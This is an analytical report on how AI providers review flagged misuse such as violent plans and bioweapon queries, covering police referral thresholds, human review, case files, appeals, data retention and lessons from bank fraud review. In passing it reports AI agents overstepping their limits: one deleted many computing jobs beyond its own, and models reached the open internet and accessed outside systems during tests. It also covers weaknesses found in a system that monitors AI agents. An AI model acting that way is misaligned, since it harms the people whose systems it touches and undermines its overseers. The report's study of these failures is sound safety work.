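OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, and so before the shooting. O'Leary doesn't say when the new criteria took effect. If they took effect before February, reviewing recently banned accounts under them might have led to a referral in time. OpenAI has since reviewed past cases, according to a statement from the federal AI minister's office in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. Whenever a provider changes a referral threshold, it should immediately review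 the cases that fell just short of the old one.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) sets out the company's current procedure for handling accounts flagged for violence. Trained staff assess each account in context and then dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it. A smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

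Requiring a human decision would have changed nothing in June 2025, because people, not the score, made the decisions about the ban and the referral. Several of them read the conversations and discussed what to do. Naming the decision-maker might have helped a little, since an executive who has to sign a refusal with the reviewers' objections attached may think about it for longer. But that executive would have applied the same threshold, and O'Leary's letter suggests that the threshold determined the outcome.

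It is also uncertain whether a call would have prevented the attack. The RCMP already knew the user from contacts over her mental health, and the shooting came eight months after the ban. Police might have visited the home and found the guns, or found no grounds to act.

### How many referrals the police could handle

If AI companies lowered their threshold for reporting users to the police, they would report more innocent people. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, argues that reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. He also objects to a threshold that nobody outside the company can examine.

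Whether these cases would overwhelm the police depends on numbers OpenAI hasn't published. If it banned 1,000 accounts a year for violent scenarios in one country, and officers spent 10 hours on each, the work would take about six full-time officers. That is worthwhile if even one case in 1,000 leads to a shooting that the police could prevent. At 100,000 accounts, it would take about 560 officers, and nearly everyone they visited would be harmless. If a provider published how many cases its reviewers escalated and how many it referred to the police, outsiders could judge which scenario is closer to the truth.

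### Biological queries and the test of imminence

In the biological cases that the Wall Street Journal reported on 25 July 2026, OpenAI banned the users but referred none of them. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers accurate enough to be deadly. Some users had asked about spreading pathogens through the air or making measles resistant to vaccines (Realitatea, *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*). The Journal couldn't establish whether users were making real attempts or testing the chatbot's limits.

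OpenAI said it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. It also said it reports conversations when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. Users also asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions.

None of this shows who decided against the referrals, or whether anyone considered them one by one. There were few enough users to do so. If "hundreds" means 500 in a year, spending 45 minutes on each case would take 375 hours, about a third of one reviewer's annual reading time. Finding those users among the false flags takes far more work, but OpenAI had already done that.

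A named decision-maker would have mattered more in these users' cases than in the Tumbler Ridge case. A dozen people discussed the Tumbler Ridge account, and OpenAI has since explained its decision, but nobody has publicly explained why OpenAI didn't refer the user who asked about ricin and then talked of killing his parents. A record of who decided and why would at least let the company check whether someone had weighed the threat and dismissed it, or whether the ban had closed the case automatically.

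OpenAI's threshold works poorly for biological cases, even when a careful person applies it. Someone planning a shooting can act within hours of getting a gun, but providers expect a novice to need weeks or months of help with a biological weapon. For most of that time the danger isn't imminent, even if the user's intention is serious, and by the time it becomes imminent, the user may no longer need the chatbot. A strict reading of the threshold would rule out nearly every biological referral except those about poisons.

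For biology, a provider could ask how credible the intention is, how many people the weapon could kill and how far the user has got. A stated wish to kill together with a request for a workable method would be enough for a referral, regardless of when the user planned to act, but a technical question from an unidentified user would not be. In cases between these, the provider could keep the restriction in place, ask the user for more information and set a date to review the case again.

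### Whether the law requires a referral

US law imposes no general duty to refer such users. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including biological ones, within seven days, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). That description covers what a model can do or has done, but leaves unclear whether one user's request would count as an incident.

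Canada introduced its Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, on 10 June 2026. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the bill would require a chatbot service to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. It would not require the company to call the police. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes the bill's transparency duty as publishing policies and statistics rather than reporting each incident. Chatbot operators would have to publish safety plans that include their procedures for notifying law enforcement, according to a summary by another law firm, BLG (*Canada moves to regulate online safety*, 2026).

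A new regulator would also issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP of content that may signal a deadly attack, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Companies would then no longer set the threshold entirely by themselves. On 19 November a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on the bill, CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reported, and the Senate had yet to consider it.

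The crisis rule would do little about most biological cases, because someone who asks how to grow a virus usually doesn't say they want to hurt anyone. The guidelines could cover such requests if the regulator chose to include them.

Canadians disagree about whether to go further. Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, wants enforceable reporting duties like those banks and health professionals already have. Neilson, in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, expects even the current bill to make companies overcautious at the expense of users' privacy and free expression. He is vice president of a group that campaigns against the bill. His worry would apply more strongly to a duty that punished only missed referrals, since a company could protect itself by reporting everyone. A fair duty would need to protect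 a company that carefully reviewed a case and decided not to refer it.

In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act (2022) requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The law defines a hosting service as one that stores information at a user's request, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as one.

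Courts may create a duty to report before legislatures do. On 21 September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in California, alleging that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". According to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, the province claims that OpenAI ignored its own reviewers' advice to make that call.

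The commentator Sharma (2026) writes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that the claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist whose patient had threatened to kill a woman. The state's supreme court held that therapists have a duty to protect people their patients seriously threaten. No court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company. A therapist knows the patient, and the victim in *Tarasoff* was identifiable, whereas a provider may know neither who the user is nor whom they might harm. The comparison is therefore weakest for the biological cases in which the most people could die.

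### When a human decision counts in law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

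According to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human step. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023, holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, to explain her score, and it gave her only a general description of the method. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

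Otherwise neither company would have owed her an explanation of the score, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan. An AI provider could create the same gap if it bought misuse scores from another company and banned users with high scores.

When the same company calculates the score and decides the case, how often its reviewers disagree with the score helps show whether they really decide. In the constructed example, a reviewer clears about 92% of the cases that software has flagged, so the score doesn't determine the outcome. If reviewers confirmed 99% of a high-confidence queue, they might be confirming flags without reading the cases, or the detector might be very good. Planting harmless accounts with high scores in the queue would help show which.

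It is less certain that Article 22 covers a ban from a chatbot. Losing a tool for writing emails probably isn't as serious as being refused a loan, but losing one that a laboratory depends on might be. A police referral would more likely count as a significant effect. If the article did apply to OpenAI's identifier blocks, the statement that OpenAI can't unblock an identifier would be hard to defend, because human intervention is useless if the reviewer can't change the result.

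Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a more detailed rule on human oversight, but it probably doesn't apply to misuse detectors because it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Designers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

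The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, hiring and several kinds of police work, but not a company's monitoring of its own service for biological misuse. The law enforcement entries cover tools used by the police or on their behalf, so a provider that screened users for the police might fall under them. A provider could still use Article 14, which requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, as a checklist. But a system designed this way may still have nobody with the time to oversee it.

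### The named person as an excuse

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. Green concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, partly because they defer to the algorithm or override it for bad reasons. Worse, in his view, the promise of oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets those who chose it avoid responsibility. He wants an agency to show first that the algorithm is appropriate, and then that there is evidence the proposed oversight works.

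Green wrote about governments, but the objection also applies to AI providers. A provider could deploy a detector with a precision of 0.09%, point to its human reviewers whenever virologists complained, and never fix the detector.

A human reviewer can end up taking the blame when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash. The car part protects the driver, but these people end up protecting the technology and its makers at their own expense. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. She argues that in both cases operators took much of the blame for failures of systems they had limited control over.

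A named decision-maker could easily take the blame for a failure that others helped cause. If a reviewer cleared an account in 20 minutes and it later turned out to belong to an attacker, the company could give the reviewer's name to the press. The manager who doubled the caseload and the engineer who raised the threshold wouldn't appear in the case file.

The person named as the decision-maker should be whoever had the power to decide. According to the Journal's account of Tumbler Ridge, reviewers wanted to call the police and managers refused. Putting a reviewer's name on that decision would have been dishonest. A manager who overrules a reviewer about a referral should become the named decision-maker and write down why.

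Reviewers need time and information to use their authority well. At 30 cases a week, a reviewer has about 50 minutes for each, and at 60 cases only 25, which may not be enough to read the account's history. Reviewers need to see the original messages as well as the score, and to be able to consult a specialist or question the user. A reviewer who lacks these should be able to leave the case open, with the restriction in place, instead of having to sign off on a guess.

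Reviewers also need to be able to disagree safely, and being named makes it harder for them to oppose a ban. The families of shooting victims sue and newspapers report the story, while a wrongly banned biologist usually moves to another model. A reviewer who knows this has a reason to ban whenever in doubt. Managers can counteract this by checking wrongful bans as carefully as missed attackers, and by judging each decision on what the reviewer could have known at the time.

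None of this fully answers Green, because good working conditions don't prove that reviewers improve the decisions. A provider can test whether they do by giving planted cases to the reviewers and to the software alone, then comparing their mistakes. If the reviewers clear more of the harmless accounts without missing more of the harmful ones, human review is worth keeping. If they do no better than the software, the provider shouldn't cite them as a safeguard, and it has even less reason to make a ban permanent.

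## Case files, appeals and outside checks

The case file records what the software and the reviewer each decided, and why. A provider needs this record to compare its reviewers with the software, to handle appeals, and to trace the people affected when engineers find a fault in a detector. The file should let someone who has never met the reviewer work out what happened and judge whether the decision was reasonable.

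### A case closed as harmless

In a hypothetical case, a technician at a veterinary laboratory spends nine days asking a model for help with a report on a bird flu test for chickens. Both detectors flag a question about the courier's form for sending samples to another laboratory, and software restricts the account's access to biology topics for two days.

| What the file holds | Entry |
|---|---|
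| Flag | 3 March, 09:14, on the message about the courier's form |
| Detectors | First stage: version 4.2, score 0.81, threshold 0.70. Second stage: version 2.0, score 0.64, threshold 0.60 |
| Evidence shown | All 22 messages; score and AI summary hidden until after the first reading |
| Evidence missing | Proof of the user's employer; any other accounts |
| Reviewer | Carla, a generalist. Judged the case harmless at 14:05 and didn't change her mind after seeing the score |
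| Specialist | Mei, a veterinary virologist |
| Software's recommendation | Extend the restriction |
| Named decision-maker | Tom, who leads the team |
| Decision and reasons | Harmless. The questions fit a routine test report, and the user never asked how to grow or alter the virus |
| Dissent | Mei would first have asked the user to name the laboratory |
| Action | Restriction lifted 4 March, 15:40; no rule broken |

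Tom's decision is an override because he departed from the software's recommendation. If the account later turned out to belong to an attacker, an investigator could see that Tom had no proof of the user's employer and that a colleague had wanted to ask for it, and could fairly criticize him for this. Without the entry on dissent, Mei might be blamed for a decision she had argued against.

If engineers discover in May that version 4.2 of a detector flags any mention of a courier, they can use the recorded version numbers to list every case it opened and reread the ones that ended in a ban. The file also helps the technician if the same work triggers another flag in June, because the next reviewer can see that a person has already examined it and won't treat the second flag as a sign of persistence.

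Missing records can make an incident hard to investigate, as in a case unrelated to biology that Anthropic has described. An AI agent working for an Anthropic employee deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because neither the company's logging nor its monitoring covered the employee's AI use, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

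### Eleven months without flags

A much larger gap affected the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors had around 133 million exchanges there without biological blocking. According to The Next Web's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, a setting meant for internal use had turned the blocking off. The setting also turned off logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

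Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, rather than Anthropic itself. Anthropic admits that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it worries about, those seeking known chemical or biological weapons. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic says in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

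Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), written while the gap was still open, lists manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers among the company's protections. The contractors were exempt in practice, but Anthropic had not vetted them. The report rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic has since changed that rating to low and acknowledges that it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

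The missing flags should have been easy to notice. There were 133 million exchanges in eleven months, or about 400,000 a day. At the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on ordinary traffic, the classifiers would have produced about 200 flags a day. A count of zero would have looked wrong within a day, especially on platforms where red-teamers were deliberately writing harmful prompts.

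A provider can check with little effort whether a detector has stopped producing flags. Each day, it can test the detector on every platform by sending a message that should trigger it, and alert a named person if no flag arrives. It should also keep a log of which detectors are running, separate from the log of flags, so that one setting can't turn off both logs.

Anthropic had better records for a smaller incident involving its data-labelling vendors. A few contractors obtained an access key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks without biological blocking. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes. It then reviewed the logs and concluded that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

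### What the later search could establish

For the larger gap, Anthropic had to search the stored transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 of them. Staff read the 62 from ordinary contractor work and a sample of those from red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that no ordinary contractor openly asked for help with a weapon, because Sonnet 5 would probably have marked such a conversation.

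It is weaker evidence about red-teamers. The search marked 378 red-teaming transcripts, and a random 30 of them contained nothing concerning. At 95% confidence, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be concerning. Red-teaming was also the role Anthropic thought an attacker could have used. Staff could have read the other 348 transcripts in about 260 hours, at 45 minutes each, which seems a small effort after an eleven-month failure.

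Anthropic is also reassured because most of the conversations were short. By its own account, an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks, which a short conversation can't supply. But one person could have had 40 short conversations, each unremarkable. To find such a person, Anthropic would have to group the transcripts by contractor and read each contractor's full history. The Next Web's account doesn't mention this step.

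The search also didn't recover the lost flags. At a rate of 0.05%, the original classifiers would have flagged about 66,500 exchanges, while Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a transcript can contain many exchanges and Anthropic asked Sonnet 5 only for high-risk content. Most of the 66,500 would have been harmless, but Anthropic could run the original classifiers over the stored transcripts to see which exchanges its reviewers would have received.

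Even a perfect search would have come too late to stop anyone, since the models had already answered.

A separate investigation shows why a provider shouldn't assume its first search found everything. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests and accessed other organisations' systems. It didn't find a fourth, from January, until August. Finding all four took a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic says the contractor gap also makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. thezvi agrees that this is the right concern and notes that such mistakes tend to last a long time.

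### How long to keep conversations

Anthropic could search for past misuse because it still had the transcripts. But keeping transcripts exposes every user's conversations to employees, thieves and courts, and many business customers have negotiated contracts under which the provider stores nothing.

Anthropic has overridden those contracts for its most capable models. It keeps all prompts and answers for 30 days, and customers can't opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic told customers that it won't train models on the data, will log every time a person opens it, and will delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Companies that want to keep the data themselves can now use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

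Anthropic's main reason is that a weapons project or a hacking campaign may consist of requests that each look harmless. It also says it has caught several attackers using stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and that it could do so only by comparing many requests over time. rud.is finds this second reason more convincing and compares it to the ordinary case for keeping security logs.

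Other published retention periods vary. In 2025, OpenAI kept its API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and Google kept Gemini API prompts for 55 days. Anthropic's consumer terms that year allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven, so a score could outlast its conversation by five years. A reviewer who finds an old score after the conversation has been deleted can't tell whether the flag was false, and shouldn't hold it against the user.

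If an attacker's project lasts eight weeks, a reviewer who opens the case at the end can read only the last thirty days, or about half of it. Delays also reduce what the reviewer can read. In the earlier example of an understaffed team, a case waits almost two weeks, and by then nearly half of the month that was available when the flag arrived is gone.

The provider can avoid that loss by pausing deletion of an account's messages as soon as a case opens. In the constructed example, this would preserve the conversations of about 10,400 harmless users a year, so the pause needs an end date. A reasonable rule is to delete the messages in a harmless case soon after closing it and keep only a short file like Tom's. After a ban, the provider should keep the messages it relied on for as long as the user can challenge the decision.

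If a service stores nothing, a reviewer has only a score, which isn't enough to justify a lasting action. The provider can still block answers in real time or ask the customer to investigate. A milder version of the problem arises when software does the reviewing. Microsoft wrote in documentation from late 2025 that its abuse monitoring system doesn't store the prompts and answers that a language model reviews. This helps privacy but makes it harder to check later whether the model was right to clear them.

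Providers also restrict who may read users' conversations. Microsoft requires a manager's approval for each access request, and OpenAI gives its reviewers limited access within secure systems. Anthropic logs who opens which conversations, but the log is useful only if someone outside the review team reads it, because a reviewer might look up a former partner or a rival laboratory.

Case files can become dangerous because, when a jailbreak works, the evidence includes both the harmful answer and the prompt that produced it. A thief who took a few years of these files would have a collection of the provider's worst failures. The file should therefore describe the content in general terms and link to the original messages in a separate store, which a reviewer can open only with a second person's approval. An auditor could then check most decisions without reading any dangerous text.

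### When reviewers write for the file

Reviewers who know that someone may later read their reasons tend to choose the decision that is easiest to defend, which in a biological case is usually a ban or a referral. Banks have a long history of this kind of defensive reporting when they file suspicious activity reports.

A reviewer with 50 minutes per case and a form with 40 boxes will start pasting the same sentences into each file. The files look complete, but a later reader can't tell whether the reviewer thought about the case. A shorter form with one difficult question, such as what evidence would have changed the decision, is harder to fill in without reading the conversation.

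The best check is to have a second person read the messages in a random sample of closed cases and decide each case again without seeing the first decision. The sample has to include both bans and cases closed as harmless.

In the constructed example, 61% of a single reviewer's confirmations are wrong. If a second person rechecked five confirmed cases a week, the provider would have 260 results after a year. That is enough to estimate the share of wrong confirmations to within about six percentage points, provided the second person judged correctly. The rechecks would take less than four hours a week.

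Missed attackers are harder to measure, because fewer than 1% of the cases closed as harmless involve one. Rechecking ten cases closed as harmless each week takes seven and a half hours a week and would find only three or four missed attackers a year. That is too few to compare reviewers, though each case would be worth studying in detail.

### Who decides an appeal

The three companies publish little about appeals. In its April 2026 policy on violence, OpenAI promises that people can appeal enforcement decisions and that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome". The policy doesn't state who reviews them or whether the reviewer took part in the original decision. Microsoft usually lets a business explain itself before it loses access, which is better than appealing afterwards, but its description doesn't identify who judges the explanation. Anthropic publishes how many appeals it receives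 and how many succeed.

In the first half of 2026, the provider received about 15,300 appeals a week. At ten minutes each, they would occupy about 100 reviewers, so software may well decide many of them. That could be acceptable for spam accounts. When a user appeals a ban for biological misuse, a person who had no part in the first decision should review it.

A new reader on appeal has the same effect as the second reader in the constructed example. If users were banned whenever a single reader confirmed a flag, and everyone appealed, an independent second reader would restore access to an average of 9.5 of the 10 harmless users banned each week. Only about five would get their accounts back if the second reader repeated half of the first reader's mistakes, perhaps because the file opened with the first reader's conclusions.

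Appeals also help some attackers, because the independent reader would wrongly clear about 1.3 of the 6.4 real ones. A provider can limit the damage by restoring ordinary use after a successful appeal and asking for proof of identity and employer before restoring access to sensitive biology.

A user needs to know the reason for a ban to argue against it. A virologist can't respond meaningfully to a notice that reads only "You broke our usage policy." The provider could identify the conversation and the broad concern, such as questions about altering a virus, and invite the user to explain the project. It can keep the score and threshold private.

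### European complaint rules

European law would give users more than this, if it applies. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that suspends a user for breaking its terms to explain the facts it relied on and disclose any use of automated means. As with the duty to report crimes, it is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

The Act's stronger rights cover online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' content to the public. Platforms must accept complaints for at least six months after a decision, and can't decide them by automated means alone. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't spread anything to the public, so these rights probably don't cover most bans for biological misuse. A provider could still adopt the six-month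 period voluntarily, but would then have to keep the evidence for longer than 30 days.

The GDPR's right of access is a more reliable route because it applies regardless of how the law classifies the chatbot. A user in the EU can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them and should normally receive it within a month. The company may leave out parts that would harm other people's rights, and would probably argue that details of its detectors are confidential.

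### What outsiders can inspect

Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed public source on how one provider's safeguards have failed. The company can redact sensitive passages, but since July 2026 its rules have required it to mark the redactions. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust did not request one for the August report, even though that report disclosed the contractor gap.

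In an earlier outside review, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used some unpublished material to examine the February report's section on AI that automates research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion of very low risk (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). METR's summary of the review (2026) adds that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. A review team could make the same mistake by counting cases with expired evidence as harmless.

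A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. That system resembles a biological review queue because software filters the alerts and people read about 50 cases a week. Anthropic has published figures on the filter, which according to thezvi cuts false positives about 185-fold but in two cases also discards most of the true positives. Equivalent figures for biological flags would let outsiders replace many of the assumptions in the constructed example.

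Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test Anthropic's models and safeguards. They are good at finding jailbreaks, but a jailbreak test can't show whether reviewers treat virologists fairly. To check that, an auditor would need to read closed cases and decide them again. Doing this for 200 cases a year would take about 150 hours, and the institute's staff already handle sensitive material.

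Anthropic could also publish the numbers of biology flags, cases opened, bans and referrals without revealing a threshold. It already publishes similar figures for child abuse material, separated by how it found the content. In the first half of 2026, it made 12,614 reports after matching known images and 2,018 after a classifier detected new ones.

Politicians can send a company questions, but it doesn't have to answer them. On 10 August 2026, members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about the three hacking incidents it had disclosed and complained that it had not yet released the relevant logs, according to the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). A follow-up letter listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether it could now confirm that there had been only three incidents.

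State laws in the US give the authorities somewhat more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, disclose how far they used outside evaluators, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The act doesn't require an independent audit. Its definition of an incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and loss of control over a model, so the contractor gap might not have qualified. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

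## Which practices of fraud and money-laundering review transfer

For decades, bank staff have reviewed flags from software that looks for signs of money laundering (disguising where criminal money came from). Much of what the software flags is innocent. US law also specifies when a bank must tell the authorities and what it may tell the customer, which AI providers have mostly had to decide for themselves.

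Most of these rules come from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970. Banks send their reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of bank regulators, publishes the manual examiners use to inspect banks. The manual's chapter *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* describes the process examiners expect to find.

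### From alert to report

Suppose a bakery owner normally deposits about $4,000 in cash a week, and then deposits $9,500 on each of three days. Banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and splitting a larger sum to avoid that report is called structuring and is illegal. The bank's software compares the deposits with her usual pattern and raises an alert.

An analyst first looks for an ordinary explanation for the deposits, such as the sale of a delivery van. FinCEN (2025) and the bank regulators told banks in a joint FAQ that deposits near the $10,000 limit don't by themselves require a report. The bank also needs some reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the limit.

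If the analyst can't explain the deposits, an investigator studies the account, public sources and the bank's information about the customer, and recommends whether to file a suspicious activity report. One person or a committee then makes the final decision. Large banks may have a separate department for each step, while a small bank may give several steps to one employee. The bank must file if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions totalling $5,000 or more involve illegal activity. It doesn't have to confirm the crime, because that is law enforcement's job.

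The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The period starts when a review gives the bank reason to suspect the customer, which may be long after the alert. If the bakery alert waits three weeks for an analyst and the investigation takes two more, the bank can still file on time 65 days after the alert. For the earlier steps, FFIEC asks only for a review within a "reasonable period of time". If a case needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once.

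After filing a report, the bank notifies its board of directors and keeps the report and its supporting documents for five years. People independent of the monitoring team test whether the software detects what it should. Examiners may reread individual decisions, mainly to find out whether the bank's process works.

### How many alerts lead to a report

Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They filed 4.3 million in 2022. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025 and attributes a little over half of the reports to banks, savings associations and credit unions.

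FinCEN's annual figures cover reports but not the alerts that banks dismissed. The usual source for those is a survey of 19 banks, *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks. In 2017 the 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. At those rates, fewer than two alerts in 1,000 led to a follow-up.

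People in the industry often claim that 90 to 95% of alerts are false. In the survey, 96% of alerts led to no report, but that is a different measure, because an analyst may have dismissed an alert about real laundering and a bank may have reported an innocent customer. In the constructed example for biology, 96% of cases are false in the sense that the accounts are harmless by assumption, and no bank can directly observe the equivalent share of its own alerts.

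The reports can be useful even when few are followed up, because investigators also search them later. A weak report about the bakery may become useful three years later, when another bank reports its supplier. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7% of the investigations opened by the criminal division of the US tax agency began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, usually a suspicious activity report, but the main subject appeared in at least one such filing in 88.6% of its new cases. The 88.6% figure overstates how much the reports help, because the filings include 21.5 million routine cash reports a year, and many business owners appear in those.

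### Faster feedback from card fraud

Card fraud review is much faster. The bank that issued a card has to approve or decline a payment while the customer waits, so software decides. An online shop has until the parcel ships to decide. Its software accepts most orders, rejects some, and sends the doubtful ones to a person, who may compare the billing and delivery addresses, check whether the same device has used several cards, or call the customer.

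When a reviewer approves a fraudulent order, the real cardholder usually notices the charge and disputes it, and the card issuer reverses the payment. This reversal, called a chargeback, reaches the shop within weeks or months and identifies the order, so the shop can trace the mistake to the original score and the reviewer. If a reviewer approves 500 doubtful orders a month and 3% come back as chargebacks, three months of work produces about 45 known mistakes to learn from. In the constructed biological example, the whole team misses about 1.6 real cases a week and may never hear about any of them.

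Chargebacks are imperfect evidence of fraud, because some customers dispute purchases they made. They also don't show how many good orders the shop rejected. A shop can estimate this by shipping a small random sample of the orders it would normally refuse, since each mistake costs only the price of an order. An AI provider can't responsibly run the same test by answering suspected weapons requests.

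An AI provider gets some feedback about harmless users. A banned virologist may win an appeal, or a flagged user may later pass the checks for trusted access, and the provider can link either result to the original flag. Retraining on these cases should reduce false positives among scientists. But it would give the detector almost no information about attackers, and attackers who passed the checks would be labeled harmless in the training data.

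### What is different about biology

| | Card fraud | Money laundering | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases to learn from | Many, through chargebacks | Some, through investigations and convictions | Very few |
| Who receives a report | The card issuer, from the cardholder | FinCEN, by law | Police or security agencies, with no routine system |
| Harm from one missed case | Usually the price of an order | Usually a small part of a larger flow of money | Thousands of deaths or more, in the worst case |

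An AI provider in the US can call the FBI about a biological threat, but no agency collects such reports from every AI company on a standard form, as FinCEN does for banks. A bank can therefore report a suspicion and leave the investigation to the authorities, while an AI provider has to judge whether a case is serious enough to pass on.

Bank regulators also accept that banks will miss some crime. In its proposed reform of April 2026, FinCEN acknowledges that a programme can be effective without preventing every minor misuse, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). That is reasonable when the typical miss is small, but in biology one miss could cause more harm than the team has ever prevented.

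A shop can set its threshold for reviewing orders by comparing the cost of a review with the expected loss from fraud. If reviewing a $200 order costs $3, the review pays for itself when the chance of fraud is above 1.5%, assuming the reviewer catches it. The shop can then use chargebacks to check whether about 1.5% of the orders it scored at that level were fraudulent. An AI provider can do the same calculation for biological misuse, but it has to guess both the probability and the loss, and it won't learn from experience that a guess was wrong until after serious harm has occurred.

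### Opening and closing a case

AI providers can easily copy banks' practice of separating alerts from cases. FFIEC tells banks that a software alert on a transaction doesn't count as detecting suspicious activity, because an inheritance or a property sale can look just as odd. Likewise, a flag on a virologist's account shouldn't count as detecting misuse. The separation works in banking because the investigator knows who the customer is and can look up years of transactions. A provider may have only an email address and a month of messages, but it can read what the user was trying to do, while a bank sees mostly names and amounts.

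Banks must also appoint a compliance officer responsible for the whole programme. FFIEC expects this officer or senior management to approve most changes to the monitoring system. At an AI provider, the same rule would stop an engineer from raising a flagging threshold to shorten the review queue without anyone senior noticing. FinCEN's proposal would require the officer to be in the United States and subject to federal oversight, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

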